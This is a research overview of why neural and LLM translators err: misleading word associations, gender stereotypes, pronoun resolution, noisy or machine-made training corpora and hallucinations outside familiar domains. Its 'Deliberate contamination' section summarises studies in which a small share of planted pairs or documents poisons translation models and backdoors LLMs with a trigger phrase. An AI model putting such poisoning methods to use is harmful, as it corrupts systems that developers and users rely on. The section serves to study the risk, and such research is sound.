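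This calculation ignores grammar and word order, so it doesn't capture what a sentence means. If it still predicts which sentences a model mistranslates, the model probably relies on similar associations.

### How well the counts predict errors

The prediction worked for all three network designs that Emelin and colleagues trained on each corpus: a transformer, a recurrent network and a convolutional network. They measured it with a rank correlation. It takes every possible pair of one mistranslated and one correctly translated sentence, and asks which has the higher bias:

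r = f − u

Here f is the share of pairs in which the mistranslated sentence has the higher bias, and u is the share in which it has the lower. For the transformer trained on subtitles, r was 0.708 with simple counts. If we ignore ties, f and u add up to 1, so f is (1 + 0.708)/2, or about 85 per cent. A bias score unrelated to errors would give 50 per cent. The other five models had correlations between 0.69 and 0.73, while sentence length had almost no correlation with errors.

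For each corpus, the researchers then compared the 3,000 test sentences with the highest bias to 3,000 random ones. The models chose the wrong sense up to 6.1 times as often in the high-bias sentences. Accuracy reached 96 per cent on the random sentences, while the transformer, the best model, got 77 to 82 per cent of the high-bias ones right.

Even on sentences chosen for their misleading context, the best model was right about four times in five, so the models didn't simply follow word associations. But a user who sees only the 96 per cent figure would not expect that model to fail on about a fifth of sentences with a misleading neighbouring word.

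### Rare senses as a rival explanation

The high-bias sentences could also be hard because their correct senses are rare. A sense that is frequent in the corpus appears often alongside common words, so its counts with those words are high. This means the bias towards a wrong sense tends to be high when the correct sense is rare. Models are known to do badly on rare senses anyway, perhaps just because they have seen few examples.

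Emelin and colleagues checked this by building another set of 3,000 sentences, using the rarest sense of each noun. This set shared 73 per cent of its sentences with the high-bias set for subtitles and 64 per cent for news. They conclude that the bias score partly reflects how frequent a sense is but also adds new information. Because the overlap is so large, the sixfold rise in errors is weak evidence that misleading context alone causes them.

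Mutual information reduces this problem a little because it divides by the frequency of the sense. It predicted errors nearly as well as the simple counts, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.71. But a rare sense still has fewer recorded attractors, so more of the words in its sentences count as zero. Comparing high-bias and low-bias sentences in which a noun has the same sense would be a cleaner test.

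A sense of a word may be missing from the corpus altogether, and then no context will help the model. A 2023 article in The Conversation gives the example of "deadly", which can mean "excellent" in Australia, a usage that comes from Aboriginal English. Parallel texts are almost always in the standard language, so a model learns only the meaning "causing death". This error comes from a gap in the data rather than a spurious cue, so it needs a different remedy.

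### Adding a single adjective

Emelin and colleagues avoided part of the confound by changing sentences without changing the correct sense of an ambiguous noun. They added an adjective associated with a wrong sense, or replaced an existing adjective with one. One model correctly translated the boot of a car as "Kofferraum", but when the sentence said "large boot", it wrote "Stiefel", the footwear. Calling the bugs in a piece of music "nasty" changed their translation to "Käfer", the insects.

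Such a test is fair only if a human reader would still understand the altered sentence. The researchers therefore left out sentences that already seemed ambiguous, and used only adjectives that described the noun in its correct sense elsewhere in the corpus. They also rejected any altered sentence that an English language model scored as much less natural than the original. Two bilingual judges chose the wrong sense in 11.23 per cent of the altered sentences and 11.45 per cent of ordinary ones, so the adjectives didn't make the meaning less clear to people. The judges did rate the altered sentences as slightly less natural, though their ratings agreed poorly.

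For each corpus, the researchers selected the 10,000 altered sentences with the most strongly biased adjectives. A change counted as a success only if the model had translated the noun correctly before and now used the sense associated with the adjective. Success rates ranged from 4.62 to 24.39 per cent, depending on the model and the corpus, and were higher for the models trained on subtitles.

These rates are modest, but they are evidence that the adjective itself matters, since the correct sense is equally rare before and after the change. Fadaee and Monz found that trivial edits often change a translation for no clear reason, but strongly biased adjectives succeeded up to 4.25 times as often as randomly chosen changes, which is hard to explain by volatility alone. The comparison probably overstates somewhat how useful the bias score is, because the selected changes all affected an adjective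 attached to the ambiguous noun, where changes worked best, while the random ones seem to have included adjectives elsewhere in the sentence.

Changes that fooled one model mostly did not fool another. Emelin and colleagues took the altered sentences that fooled at least one of two models and calculated the share that fooled both. For models with different network designs, the share was 10 to 18 per cent with subtitles and 6 to 9 per cent with news. Even for two transformers that differed only in their random starting parameters, it was only 25 per cent with subtitles and 12 per cent with news.

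The corpus therefore contains many associations that a model could learn, and which ones a particular model relies on depends partly on chance. Near-ties between two senses may also explain some of the difference. Either way, if a new version correctly translates the sentences that an earlier model mistranslated, a developer can't assume that it has stopped relying on such cues.

All six models in these experiments were small dedicated translation models. LLMs were probably trained on more examples of rare word senses, so these error rates are a poor guide to how LLMs translate ambiguous words.

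### Gender stereotypes as spurious cues

The English word "doctor" can refer to a man or a woman, but Spanish normally requires a choice between "el doctor" and "la doctora". In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the pronoun "her" shows that the doctor is a woman. If most doctors in the training data are men and most nurses are women, a model may rely on the profession, which is a spurious cue, instead of the pronoun, and write "el doctor".

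*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, the standard test for this. It combines two existing collections into 3,888 English sentences, each with two people described by their roles and a pronoun that refers to one of them. Men and women are almost equally common, and so are roles that match gender stereotypes and roles that contradict them, judged by US employment statistics. The pronoun is gender-neutral in 240 of the sentences.

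The test needs no reference translations. A program aligns the profession with its translation and reads the gender from the article or the word's ending. Native speakers who checked samples agreed with the program 87 per cent of the time on average, and with each other 90 per cent of the time.

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial services and two research models on up to eight target languages. The commercial services gave the right gender in 29 to 74 per cent of sentences. They did better on men than on women in every case except Microsoft's German translations, where there was no difference. Every system also did better when a person's role matched the gender stereotype. This gap ranged from 5.3 points for SYSTRAN in Arabic to 47.3 for Amazon in Hebrew. The score used for this comparison combines missed and wrongly assigned genders.

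The researchers then added "pretty" before the women's roles and "handsome" before the men's. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1 to 63.5 per cent in Spanish and from 37.7 to 48.9 per cent in Russian. The pronoun already gave the person's gender, so the adjectives added no information about it. The stereotype associated with the adjective partly cancelled the one associated with the role, much as an inserted adjective could change the sense of a noun.

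In one of their examples, "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen", Google Translate used the masculine "el panadero" for the baker but the feminine "ella" for "she". The system had evidently processed the pronoun, but either had not connected it with the baker or had done so without changing the noun. When the sentence said "the pretty baker", Google Translate used the feminine "la panadera bonita".

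### Gender in LLM translators

WinoMT has a weakness as a test of what a model relies on, because following stereotypes gives the right answer half the time. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) therefore scores sentences in pairs that differ only in the pronoun, such as "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because he was helpful" and the same sentence with "she". A pair counts as correct only if the model gives the housekeeper the right gender in both sentences. A model that ignored the pronoun would score zero, and one that picked genders at random would get a quarter of the pairs right.

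Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) applied this to LLM translators in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*. They compared three related seven-billion-parameter models translating from English into Italian. Llama 2 is a general model, TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on monolingual and parallel text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further to follow translation instructions. The table also includes three older encoder-decoder models, and its first two columns show how often each model used the feminine form for women.

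| Model | Women in stereotypically female roles | Women in stereotypically male roles | Both versions of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 34.1% | 9.2% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 62.5% | 24.2% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 61.0% | 35.9% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 | 39.5% | 9.9% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 41.9% | 8.4% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 65.4% | 40.9% | 36.7% |

LLMs were not inherently better than other models. Llama 2 did worse than random guessing on pairs, and mBART did slightly better than the best LLM. Further training on translation didn't help either, but training on instructions nearly tripled the share of correct pairs. TowerInstruct's accuracy on women rose from 22.6 to 52.0 per cent, but its accuracy on men fell from 78.4 to 72.9 per cent.

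Manna and colleagues also replaced the pronouns with "they" to see which gender the models chose without a cue. Llama 2 and TowerBase used the masculine in about 85 per cent of the translations whose gender the program could identify, and TowerInstruct in 75 per cent. These percentages aren't error rates, because no single answer is correct and Italian conventionally uses the masculine when the gender is unknown. But this preference for the masculine helps explain the errors on pairs, since the models must depart from it to follow a feminine pronoun.

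When the models wrote the profession, one attention head in the middle of the network gave the feminine pronoun an average weight of 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came from the training that produced TowerBase, which didn't improve the translations. The researchers suggest that TowerBase had learned to pick up the pronoun but that the model started using this information only after instruction training. That would be another case of information that a model encodes without using, but the evidence is thin. The averages cover only pairs that the models got right, and the researchers call them correlational.

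These are small models built on an LLM from 2023, so we can't tell from them whether the strongest current systems ignore pronouns to the same degree. The evidence on larger models is patchier. Manna and colleagues print two translations that ChatGPT produced in September 2025, in which a male housekeeper became the feminine "la governante" and a female farmer became the masculine "il contadino". These examples show that the error still occurred, but not how often.

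*Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) tested translation from German, which marks gender much more often than English does. Most systems were still biased, but GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did better than five conventional translation services. This result differs from the comparison in Italian, but the two studies used different models and source languages, so they don't directly contradict each other.

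*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) found that all the systems it tested, including stronger models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, favoured masculine forms for occupations when translating from Basque into Spanish and French. Basque has no grammatical gender, so the models had to guess, unlike in WinoMT, where the errors came from overlooking a pronoun. Their guesses partly reflected the actual share of women in each occupation. For GPT-5, the correlation was more than 0.4, among the highest in the study.

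If a source sentence doesn't indicate gender, following employment statistics is a defensible guess, though asking the user or offering both forms would be better. Producing more masculine forms than the statistics support is harder to defend. Strong LLMs from 2025 clearly still default to masculine forms. It is less clear how often they override an explicit "she", which is a worse error for the user because it changes what the source says.

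### Pronouns that require world knowledge

Inanimate nouns cause a related problem in languages that give them a gender. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. As *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models* (2023) explains, "trophy" is masculine in French and "suitcase" is feminine, so the translation needs "il" for the trophy and "elle" for the suitcase. Grammar doesn't show which noun "it" refers to, so to choose correctly in both cases, a model must have learned, at least in effect, that large things don't fit into small containers.

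Emelin and Sennrich (2021) turned such sentences into a translation test in *Wino-X*. They began with WinoGrande, a large English collection written by crowd workers. They replaced "it" with either the correct or the wrong noun, translated the result with Google Translate, and then replaced the noun in the translation with a pronoun of the same gender. The test has 3,774 items for German, 2,988 for French and 2,238 for Russian, each with an English sentence and two translations that differ in the pronoun.

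In this test, the model scores the two existing translations rather than writing its own, and the researchers count how often the correct one has the lower perplexity. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a lower value means that the model assigns the translation's tokens a higher probability on average.

Emelin and Sennrich tested nine models, three for each language, and all scored between 49.6 and 51.1 per cent. Bilingual people averaged 84 per cent for German, 88 for French and 87 for Russian on samples of 100, so most items have an answer that people can find, though some are unclear or faulty. The models' general quality made no difference. The best models, with up to 363 million parameters, scored above 40 BLEU in French but did no better on this test than models with half that score.

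A model that ignores the deciding word would score this close to 50 per cent because of how the test is designed. Each sentence comes in two versions, such as one with "large" and one with "small", and the correct pronoun is different in each. A model that always prefers "elle" with these two nouns will be right in exactly one version. The "he" and "she" pairs work the same way, except that a model with a fixed preference scores zero on them instead of half.

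The models did have such preferences. Their choices correlated moderately to strongly with the gender of the pronoun in German and Russian (0.27 to 0.48), and less in French (0.05 to 0.24). Whether a noun came first or second in the sentence mattered much less. The researchers counted pronouns in the training data of some of the models and found that the preferred genders were the frequent ones. Surprisingly, a pronoun's overall frequency seemed to matter more than its frequency as a translation of "it".

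To test whether the models used the deciding word, Emelin and Sennrich replaced its vector with zeros, measured how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell, and compared this with the effect of removing other words. The difference was at most 0.35 standard deviations, and for three of the nine models it was indistinguishable from zero. "Large" and "small" therefore had hardly more influence on the pronoun than other words in the sentence.

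Reducing the models' preference for one gender didn't give them the knowledge they lacked. When the researchers trained the large models further on some of the test sentences as counterexamples, accuracy rose by no more than 3.2 percentage points, even though gender bias fell by more than 70 per cent in German and Russian. A training loss that also penalised wrong pronouns helped more, raising accuracy to 56 per cent in German and 59 per cent in French, but it brought no further gain in Russian. It also increased the influence of the deciding word in German and French. All of these results are far below human accuracy. A model can therefore rely on a spurious cue because it hasn't learned a better one, and removing the cue then doesn't make the model choose correctly.

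LLMs probably do have something better than word associations. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande, the English source of these sentences, where people score 94 per cent. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current LLM translators should do well on Wino-X. But WinoGrande has been public for years, and a model may have memorised some of it. In WinoGrande, the model is also asked directly which noun fits, whereas in translation it has to apply the same knowledge unprompted when choosing between "il" and "elle". The WinoGrande score doesn't show whether it does. In the 2025 WMT competition, even the best systems still had trouble with grammatical gender in some language pairs, which suggests that they don't always apply this knowledge when they translate.

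## What wrong sentence pairs and machine-made training data teach

A model that misreads "hot spring" may have learned a wrong association from correct translations. But many translations in a training corpus are wrong, and the training loss rewards a model for reproducing them as much as good ones. Researchers use the term "corpus noise" for wrong or mismatched sentence pairs in the training data, as opposed to "source noise". They disagree about what else corpus noise includes. *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compares the error types in five studies. All five count misaligned sentences and text in the wrong language as noise, but only two count duplicates.

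### How wrong pairs get into a corpus

Most large parallel corpora come from programs that search the web for texts that look like translations of each other. CCAligned paired web pages whose addresses differed only in a language code, then paired sentences that a neural network gave similar vectors. WikiMatrix paired sentences with similar vectors from different language editions of Wikipedia. But similar vectors often mean only that two sentences are about the same kind of thing. One mined pair matches "The prime minister of the UK is Boris Johnson" with a Dutch sentence that says Mark Rutte is the prime minister of the Netherlands.

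That example comes from *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), an audit in which 51 volunteers checked about 100 lines per language. The table shows the results for three parallel corpora.

| Corpus | Correct pairs, all languages weighted equally | Correct pairs, languages weighted by size | Wrong translations, all languages weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 51% | 68% |
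| CCAligned | 29% | 54% | 29% |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 83% | 19% |

Another 31 per cent of the CCAligned lines contained something that wasn't language. The auditors deliberately included the smallest languages, so the first column makes the data for French or German look worse than it is. But they also told volunteers to be lenient, and some volunteers didn't know the language and worked with dictionaries.

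For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared their results with the BLEU scores of a multilingual model trained on similar data. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct pairs, 0.66 with the size of the corpus, and 0.73 with their product, which estimates the number of correct pairs. With so few languages, the difference between 0.66 and 0.73 could be due to chance.

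Other translation systems produced some of the translations that these programs find. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, grouped 6.4 billion web sentences in 90 languages with their translations. About 57 per cent belonged to groups covering three or more languages. Translations were worse in groups that covered more languages, with the average score on a reference-free version of COMET falling from 74.5 for groups of two languages to 68.3 for groups of eight or more. The researchers conclude that machines produced most of the translations in the large groups, which are especially common in languages with little text online.

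The evidence is indirect, because nobody checked who or what had translated each sentence. The 57 per cent is a share of translated sentences, not of all sentences on the web, where only 9.4 per cent of English sentences and 17.5 per cent of French ones had a translation. The web pages date from 2017 to 2020, before LLMs were in wide use.

The mining programs probably make the problem worse. Thompson and colleagues found that LASER, the network that supplied the sentence vectors, gave machine translations higher similarity to the source than human translations of the same text. A program that sorts candidate pairs by this similarity will therefore tend to rank machine output higher.

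### Which kinds of noise do most damage

Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, measured the effect of each kind of noise. They added one kind at a time to a clean German–English corpus of about 83 million tokens per language and trained a recurrent network on the result. The network scored 27.2 BLEU without added noise. The table shows its scores when the added noise was 5, 20 or 100 per cent of the size of the clean corpus.

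| Added sentence pairs | 5% | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| German with unrelated English sentences | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.3 |
| German with English words in random order | 27.0 | 26.4 | 26.1 |
| German with French translations | 26.7 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| German with a copy of the same German | 17.6 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Unfiltered web crawl (ParaCrawl) | 27.4 | 24.7 | 17.3 |

Most kinds of noise did little harm, even when half of all pairs were wrong, but source sentences copied in place of translations were the exception. When these copies equalled 20 per cent of the clean corpus, the neural model returned 60 per cent of the test sentences untranslated. An older statistical system, which counted phrases, lost only 2.9 points with the largest amount of copies, and adding the web crawl improved its score by 1.2 points.

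In a hand check of 200 pairs from the crawl, 41 per cent were misaligned, 4 per cent were exact copies, and another 10 per cent had German on both sides. Based on the table, the copies and the German text on the English side probably caused more of the damage than the more common misaligned pairs.

Why would a small share of copies take over? One likely reason is the way beam search chooses a translation. Suppose a model has learned to begin a copy with a probability of 0.05, and that after the first word it is almost certain of each of the others. The whole copy then has a probability of about 0.05. A normal translation of 20 tokens with an average probability of 0.8 each comes to

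0.95 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.011

The model gives starting a translation a much higher probability than starting a copy, but the finished copy is more than four times as probable as the finished translation. Beam search therefore returns the copy if the copy is still among its candidates. Khayrallah and Koehn cite a study by Myle Ott and colleagues that fits this explanation. In that study, copies made up less than 2 per cent of the training data but were more common in the output of beam search, and the problem was worse when the search kept more candidates.

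A model can't learn such a shortcut from unrelated sentences, because no rule connects them with the source. But Khayrallah and Koehn made their misaligned pairs by shuffling sentences at random, and the two sides of a real misaligned pair rarely differ that much in meaning. Meng, Wu and Monz (2024), in *How to Learn in a Noisy World?*, asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much meaning the two sides shared. Misaligned pairs from ParaCrawl averaged 3.1 and shuffled pairs 1.2. In one real pair, the biggest cause of death is alcohol poisoning in the English sentence and hunting in the Dutch one.

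Meng and colleagues imitated such pairs by giving each source sentence a similar but wrong translation. A model trained on 5.8 million clean German–English pairs scored 33.5 BLEU. The score fell to 30.5 when half of the pairs were wrong in this way, and to 32.0 when the researchers left that half out. So about half of the 3-point drop came from having fewer good pairs and half from training on the wrong ones.

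The wrong pairs lowered BLEU by 1.5 points, while an equal share of shuffled sentences lowered it by 1.9 points for Khayrallah and Koehn's model. The two experiments used different models and data, but I see no evidence in them that realistic misalignment harms BLEU more than shuffling does. Realistic misalignment is harder to remove, though, because common filters did no better than chance at distinguishing these pairs from good ones.

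The French translations had a surprisingly small effect too. When the model trained on as much French as English, only 6.7 per cent of its test translations were in French. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to subject matter, because the French pairs came from a different kind of text than the test sentences. The model had apparently learned to write French mainly for German text like that in the French pairs. If so, an ordinary test can miss the effect of noise when the noisy pairs don't resemble the test sentences.

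### Four patterns of planted noise

Raunak and colleagues, whose work on inserted words linked memorisation to hallucination, also tested whether particular patterns of noise cause particular failures. They took a German–English corpus of 160,000 pairs and added 21,000 false pairs, about 12 per cent of the total, in one of four patterns:

- Different sources with different targets: 21,000 German sentences, each with its own unrelated English sentence.
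- Different sources with repeated targets: 21 English sentences, each attached to 1,000 unrelated German sentences.
- Repeated sources with different targets: 21 German sentences, each attached to 1,000 unrelated English sentences.
- Repeated pairs: 21 false pairs, each included 1,000 times.

They trained one model on each noise pattern and one without added noise, then tested them on the corpus's normal test set and on a probe set of 21 German sentences. These sentences were the repeated sources in the last two patterns but didn't appear as sources in the first two.

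| Planted pairs | BLEU, normal test | BLEU, probe set | Main failure on the probe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | 20.59 | None found |
| Different sources, different targets | 33.75 | 12.90 | 7 outputs detached from the source |
| Different sources, repeated targets | 33.26 | 12.82 | 8 outputs (38%) were planted targets |
| Repeated sources, different targets | 34.03 | 0.55 | 16 outputs (76%) repeated phrases in a loop |
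| Repeated pairs | 33.89 | 0.39 | All 21 outputs were the planted false translation |

One probe sentence is about an unpleasant situation that the speaker wants to avoid in future, and the model trained without planted noise translated it well. The model trained on repeated targets translated it as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". The model trained on repeated sources began "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and continued in the same way.

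None of this was visible in the normal test, where BLEU changed by less than 0.4 points in either direction. The false pairs came mostly from a different collection than the test sentences, so this is probably the same effect as with the French translations.

There were only 21 probe sentences, so each counts for almost 5 percentage points and the exact percentages mean little. The effects were also weaker from English into German, where 2 outputs were planted targets and 10 looped. The contrast between the patterns is still large enough to take seriously.

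Repeated targets are arguably the most worrying pattern because they affected sentences the model had never seen, whereas the loops and the planted false translations appeared on sentences that had been in the training data 1,000 times. Such extreme repetition also explains why this result doesn't contradict Dankers and colleagues' finding that models mostly fail to memorise plainly wrong translations, since most of those pairs had far less influence on training.

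The training loss suggests why repeated sources lead to loops. If a source sentence x comes with a thousand unrelated translations, it gives no useful information about any of them, and the model gets the lowest loss by ignoring it:

p(y_t | y_<t, x) ≈ p(y_t | y_<t)

The decoder then continues its own text with whatever is most common in English, much as models do at the start of training, and the output easily becomes repetitive.

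The arithmetic for repeated targets is similar to that for the copies. Each of the 21 targets appears with about 5 per cent of the falsely paired sources, and once the model has begun one of them, it can predict the rest with almost complete certainty. Raunak and colleagues explain the patterns more loosely, by what each requires of the encoder and decoder, and leave a proper investigation to future work.

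### Training on another model's translations

Developers often add machine translations to their training data on purpose, mainly in two ways. Back-translation uses text that exists only in the target language. To improve a German–English model, a developer has an English–German model translate English text into German, then trains the German–English model with the machine-made German as the source and the original English as the target. In sequence-level distillation, a large teacher model translates the source side of a parallel corpus, and a smaller, faster student model trains on these translations instead of the human ones.

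Both methods usually improve translation quality, but they can multiply a model's errors. Raunak and colleagues used their noisy models to produce both kinds of data and estimated the number of hallucinations in each. They counted a translation as a hallucination if its similarity to the source was among the lowest 1 per cent and it either repeated words in a loop or appeared as the translation of several different source sentences. The original corpus of 160,000 pairs contained 41 such cases.

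| Noise in the model that produced the data | Distillation (160,000 sentences) | Back-translation (1 million sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | Not reported |
| Different sources, different targets | 119 | 5,009 |
| Different sources, repeated targets | 688 | 7,280 |
| Repeated sources, different targets | 124 | 3 |
| Repeated pairs | 136 | 12 |

Distillation from a model without planted noise nearly tripled the number, from 41 to 120, and the repeated targets then multiplied it by almost six, to 688.

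These are rough estimates. The program could never count more than 1 per cent of the sentences, and it detected hardly any loops, so the low figures for repeated sources don't prove that those models produced clean data. Without a baseline for back-translation, it is also impossible to tell how much of the 5,009 came from the planted noise.

The text a noisy model translates seems to matter a great deal. Unrelated pairs without repetition made no difference to distillation, where the model translated its own clean training sentences. The counts were much higher in back-translation, where the English text came from the same family of collections as most of the false pairs. Repeated sources and repeated pairs had taught the models to fail on particular sentences, which new text would rarely contain.

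Back-translation might also turn one pattern of noise into another. If an English–German model gives many English sentences the same German translation, the new corpus pairs one German source with many different English targets, which is the pattern that taught models to loop. When the model trained on repeated targets produced a million back-translations, the program flagged about 176,000 of them as shared by several English sentences. Raunak and colleagues didn't train further models on this data, so they couldn't see whether those models would loop.

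### What student models inherit

Dankers and Raunak trained student models on a teacher model's translations, in five translation directions with 12 to 48 million sentence pairs each. They compared each student with a baseline of the same size trained on the original human translations. The students translated clearly better than the baselines. From English into German, the student scored 32.5 BLEU and the baseline 30.2, while the teacher scored 33.1.

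The students had also memorised more of the original corpus than the baselines, although they had never trained on it directly. On average, the teachers reproduced only 18.4 per cent of the human translations exactly, so the students' training data contained only that share of them. The students still reproduced 3.4 per cent more of the human translations word for word than the baselines did, and their rate of extractive memorisation was 57 per cent higher.

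Students also memorised text that the teacher had generated. Of all the translations that students could complete from part of the source, 59 per cent came from the teacher's output rather than the original corpus. One student, given only "Electrical industry in Dominican", completed the German phrase and added a website name, "AmarillasLatinas.net", which the teacher didn't add when given the same fragment.

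On average, looping translations were 31 per cent more common in students than in baselines, but the difference varied widely between translation directions, and there was no increase from Polish into English. Looping was rare even from French into German, where students looped most. It occurred in about 73 of every 100,000 student translations in that direction, compared with 45 for the baseline.

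The increase in looping may be partly avoidable. In the main experiment, the teachers chose the most probable next token at every step. When the English-to-German teacher used beam search instead, its student looped less often than the baseline. Giving the teachers a little more training on pairs they already translated confidently and almost exactly also reduced the students' looping, by 59 per cent on average.

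Distillation removed some errors as well. For the training pairs with the lowest estimated quality, the students' translations scored higher than the teachers' and the baselines'. In one such pair, a French phrase about a Canadian cheese was paired with German text about the world's most expensive cheese, made from donkey's milk. None of the models mentioned donkeys, and the student's translation scored highest, though it was still wrong. Students were also no more likely to reproduce the pairs with the highest counterfactual memorisation than to reproduce other pairs.

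These seemingly contradictory results would make sense if a teacher filters out isolated mistakes and passes on the ones it makes regularly. A false pair that occurs once rarely affects the teacher's translations, so it rarely reaches the student. A regular error, such as looping or attaching a website's name to a phrase, can appear in many of the teacher's translations, and the student then learns it. The planted-noise experiment fits this explanation, because only repeated targets clearly increased the number of errors in the distilled data.

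Dankers and Raunak didn't test distillation from LLMs, which matters more now than when they wrote. A student model trained on an LLM's translations would presumably inherit some of the LLM's tendencies too, but these experiments can't show which ones or how many.

### Deliberate contamination

Anyone can publish text on the web, so an outsider could plant false translations where a mining program would collect them. Raunak and colleagues' experiment with repeated pairs shows that a model can learn a false translation perfectly while its normal test score stays the same. But 1,000 copies of each pair is a lot of noise in a small corpus, and an attacker would want to succeed with far fewer.

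Published studies suggest that an attacker can make a model mistranslate chosen words or names by planting a very small share of its training data. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (2021), Chang Xu and colleagues succeeded more than half the time when planted pairs made up as little as 0.006 per cent of the training data, even for systems trained on tens of millions of pairs. In a corpus of 50 million, that would be 3,000 pairs. Jun Wang and colleagues reported in the same year that planted text in a single language, at about 0.02 per cent of the training set, can have a similar effect on systems that use back-translation.

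These percentages may understate the risk to larger corpora. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make general language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters write gibberish after a certain phrase, although the larger models had trained on far more clean text. Gibberish is simpler to teach than a believable false translation, so it is uncertain whether so few documents would work against an LLM translator. Still, adding more clean data may dilute planted text less than one would expect.

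## Translations detached from the source, and unfamiliar subject matter

Models also hallucinate when nobody has tampered with their training data. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained a model on medical texts and gave it the German sentence "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it"). The English output would fit well in a drug's information sheet but had nothing to do with the source. It was about pharmacokinetic parameters in patients with renal impairment and included a reference to section 5.2.

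### Hallucinations, omissions and mistranslations

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, divide hallucinations into the first three kinds below. The other two are errors that people easily confuse with hallucinations.

- A detached hallucination is mostly fluent and has little or no connection with the source, like the sentence about renal impairment.
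- A looping hallucination repeats words or phrases. In an example from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, an LLM correctly translated a sentence about a hotel into Chinese, then wrote the character 贸 ("trade") over and over.
- A hallucination under perturbation appears only after a small change to the input. As an invented example, a model might translate "Wo ist der Bahnhof?" correctly as "Where is the station?" but turn the misspelt "Wo ist der Banhof?" into "The committee adopted the report."
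- An omission leaves out part of the source, as when "Victor Emmanuel II of Italy" loses "of Italy".
- An ordinary mistranslation gets something wrong but still renders the sentence. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, describe a neural system that turned German text about police closing in on a man into "police stabbed him".

These categories overlap, because a change to the input can trigger either a detached sentence or a loop.

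In *HalOmi*, a collection of annotated translations in 18 directions, Dale, Voita and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for content completely unrelated to the input. Real output is not always so easy to classify. One German sentence stated that Turkey's production amounts to 1.3 per cent of Chinese production. A medical model trained by Müller and colleagues translated it as "the production in slkei is 1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". The first half of this output is a damaged translation, and the second half is invented. Drug makers grow many medicines in CHO cells, so the phrase was presumably common in the training texts.

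### Fluent output in the wrong domain

Hallucinations are especially common when a system translates text from a domain it wasn't trained on. Koehn and Knowles trained recurrent neural networks and older, phrase-based statistical systems to translate between German and English on five kinds of text, then tested each system on all five. The neural systems did worse than the statistical ones in almost every case outside their own domain. On legal text, the neural system trained on medical text scored 3.9 BLEU, while the statistical system trained on medical text scored 10.2.

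The table shows what the systems made of "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), a line from a film subtitle.

| Training texts | Neural system | Statistical system |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |
| Medicine | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 | Schaue by dich around. |
| Computing | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
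| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |

Most of the statistical translations outside the subtitle domain contain German words, so an English reader can tell that something has gone wrong. The neural translation "Take heed of your own souls" is fluent English, so a reader who doesn't see the source has no obvious reason to doubt it.

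Müller and colleagues repeated the comparison with a transformer trained on medical text. By then the neural model had caught up in BLEU, averaging 11.7 in the four unfamiliar domains against 11.8 for the statistical system, and it scored higher on medical text, with 61.5 against 58.4. But the two systems failed in very different ways. One of the researchers rated 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had produced them, and counted a translation as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent. By this definition, 35 per cent of the neural translations in unfamiliar domains were hallucinations, against 4 per cent of the statistical ones. On the Koran, 36 per cent of the neural translations were fluent, against 2 per cent of the statistical ones.

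Both systems often lost the meaning of the source. The rater judged 84 per cent of the neural translations inadequate, and 57 per cent of the statistical ones. The usual summary, that neural systems stay fluent but lose the meaning while statistical systems do the reverse, is therefore a little too simple. The ratings are also somewhat noisy, since 2 per cent of the human reference translations counted as hallucinations.

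The unfamiliar texts were translatable, since a neural model trained on all five domains averaged 35.4 BLEU on the four non-medical ones, compared with 11.7 for the medical model. Unknown words don't fully explain the medical model's low scores. About 20 per cent of the words in the computing texts and 18 per cent in the subtitles were missing from its training data, yet it scored 17.1 BLEU on computing and only 3.4 on subtitles.

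These experiments test larger domain shifts than usual, since few people would use a model trained on drug information to translate the Koran. A more realistic case is a smaller language such as Romansh, which has about 40,000 native speakers in Switzerland and parallel text in only a few domains. Müller and colleagues trained a German–Romansh model on 100,000 sentence pairs, mostly from legal text and government press releases. It scored 52.5 BLEU on similar text and 18.9 on blog posts.

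### The decoder as a language model

Because the decoder learns from large amounts of text in the target language, it is also a language model and can often predict the next word from the words it has already produced alone. Unlike a statistical system, it does not have to account for every part of the source sentence, so it can produce a complete sentence while making little use of the source.

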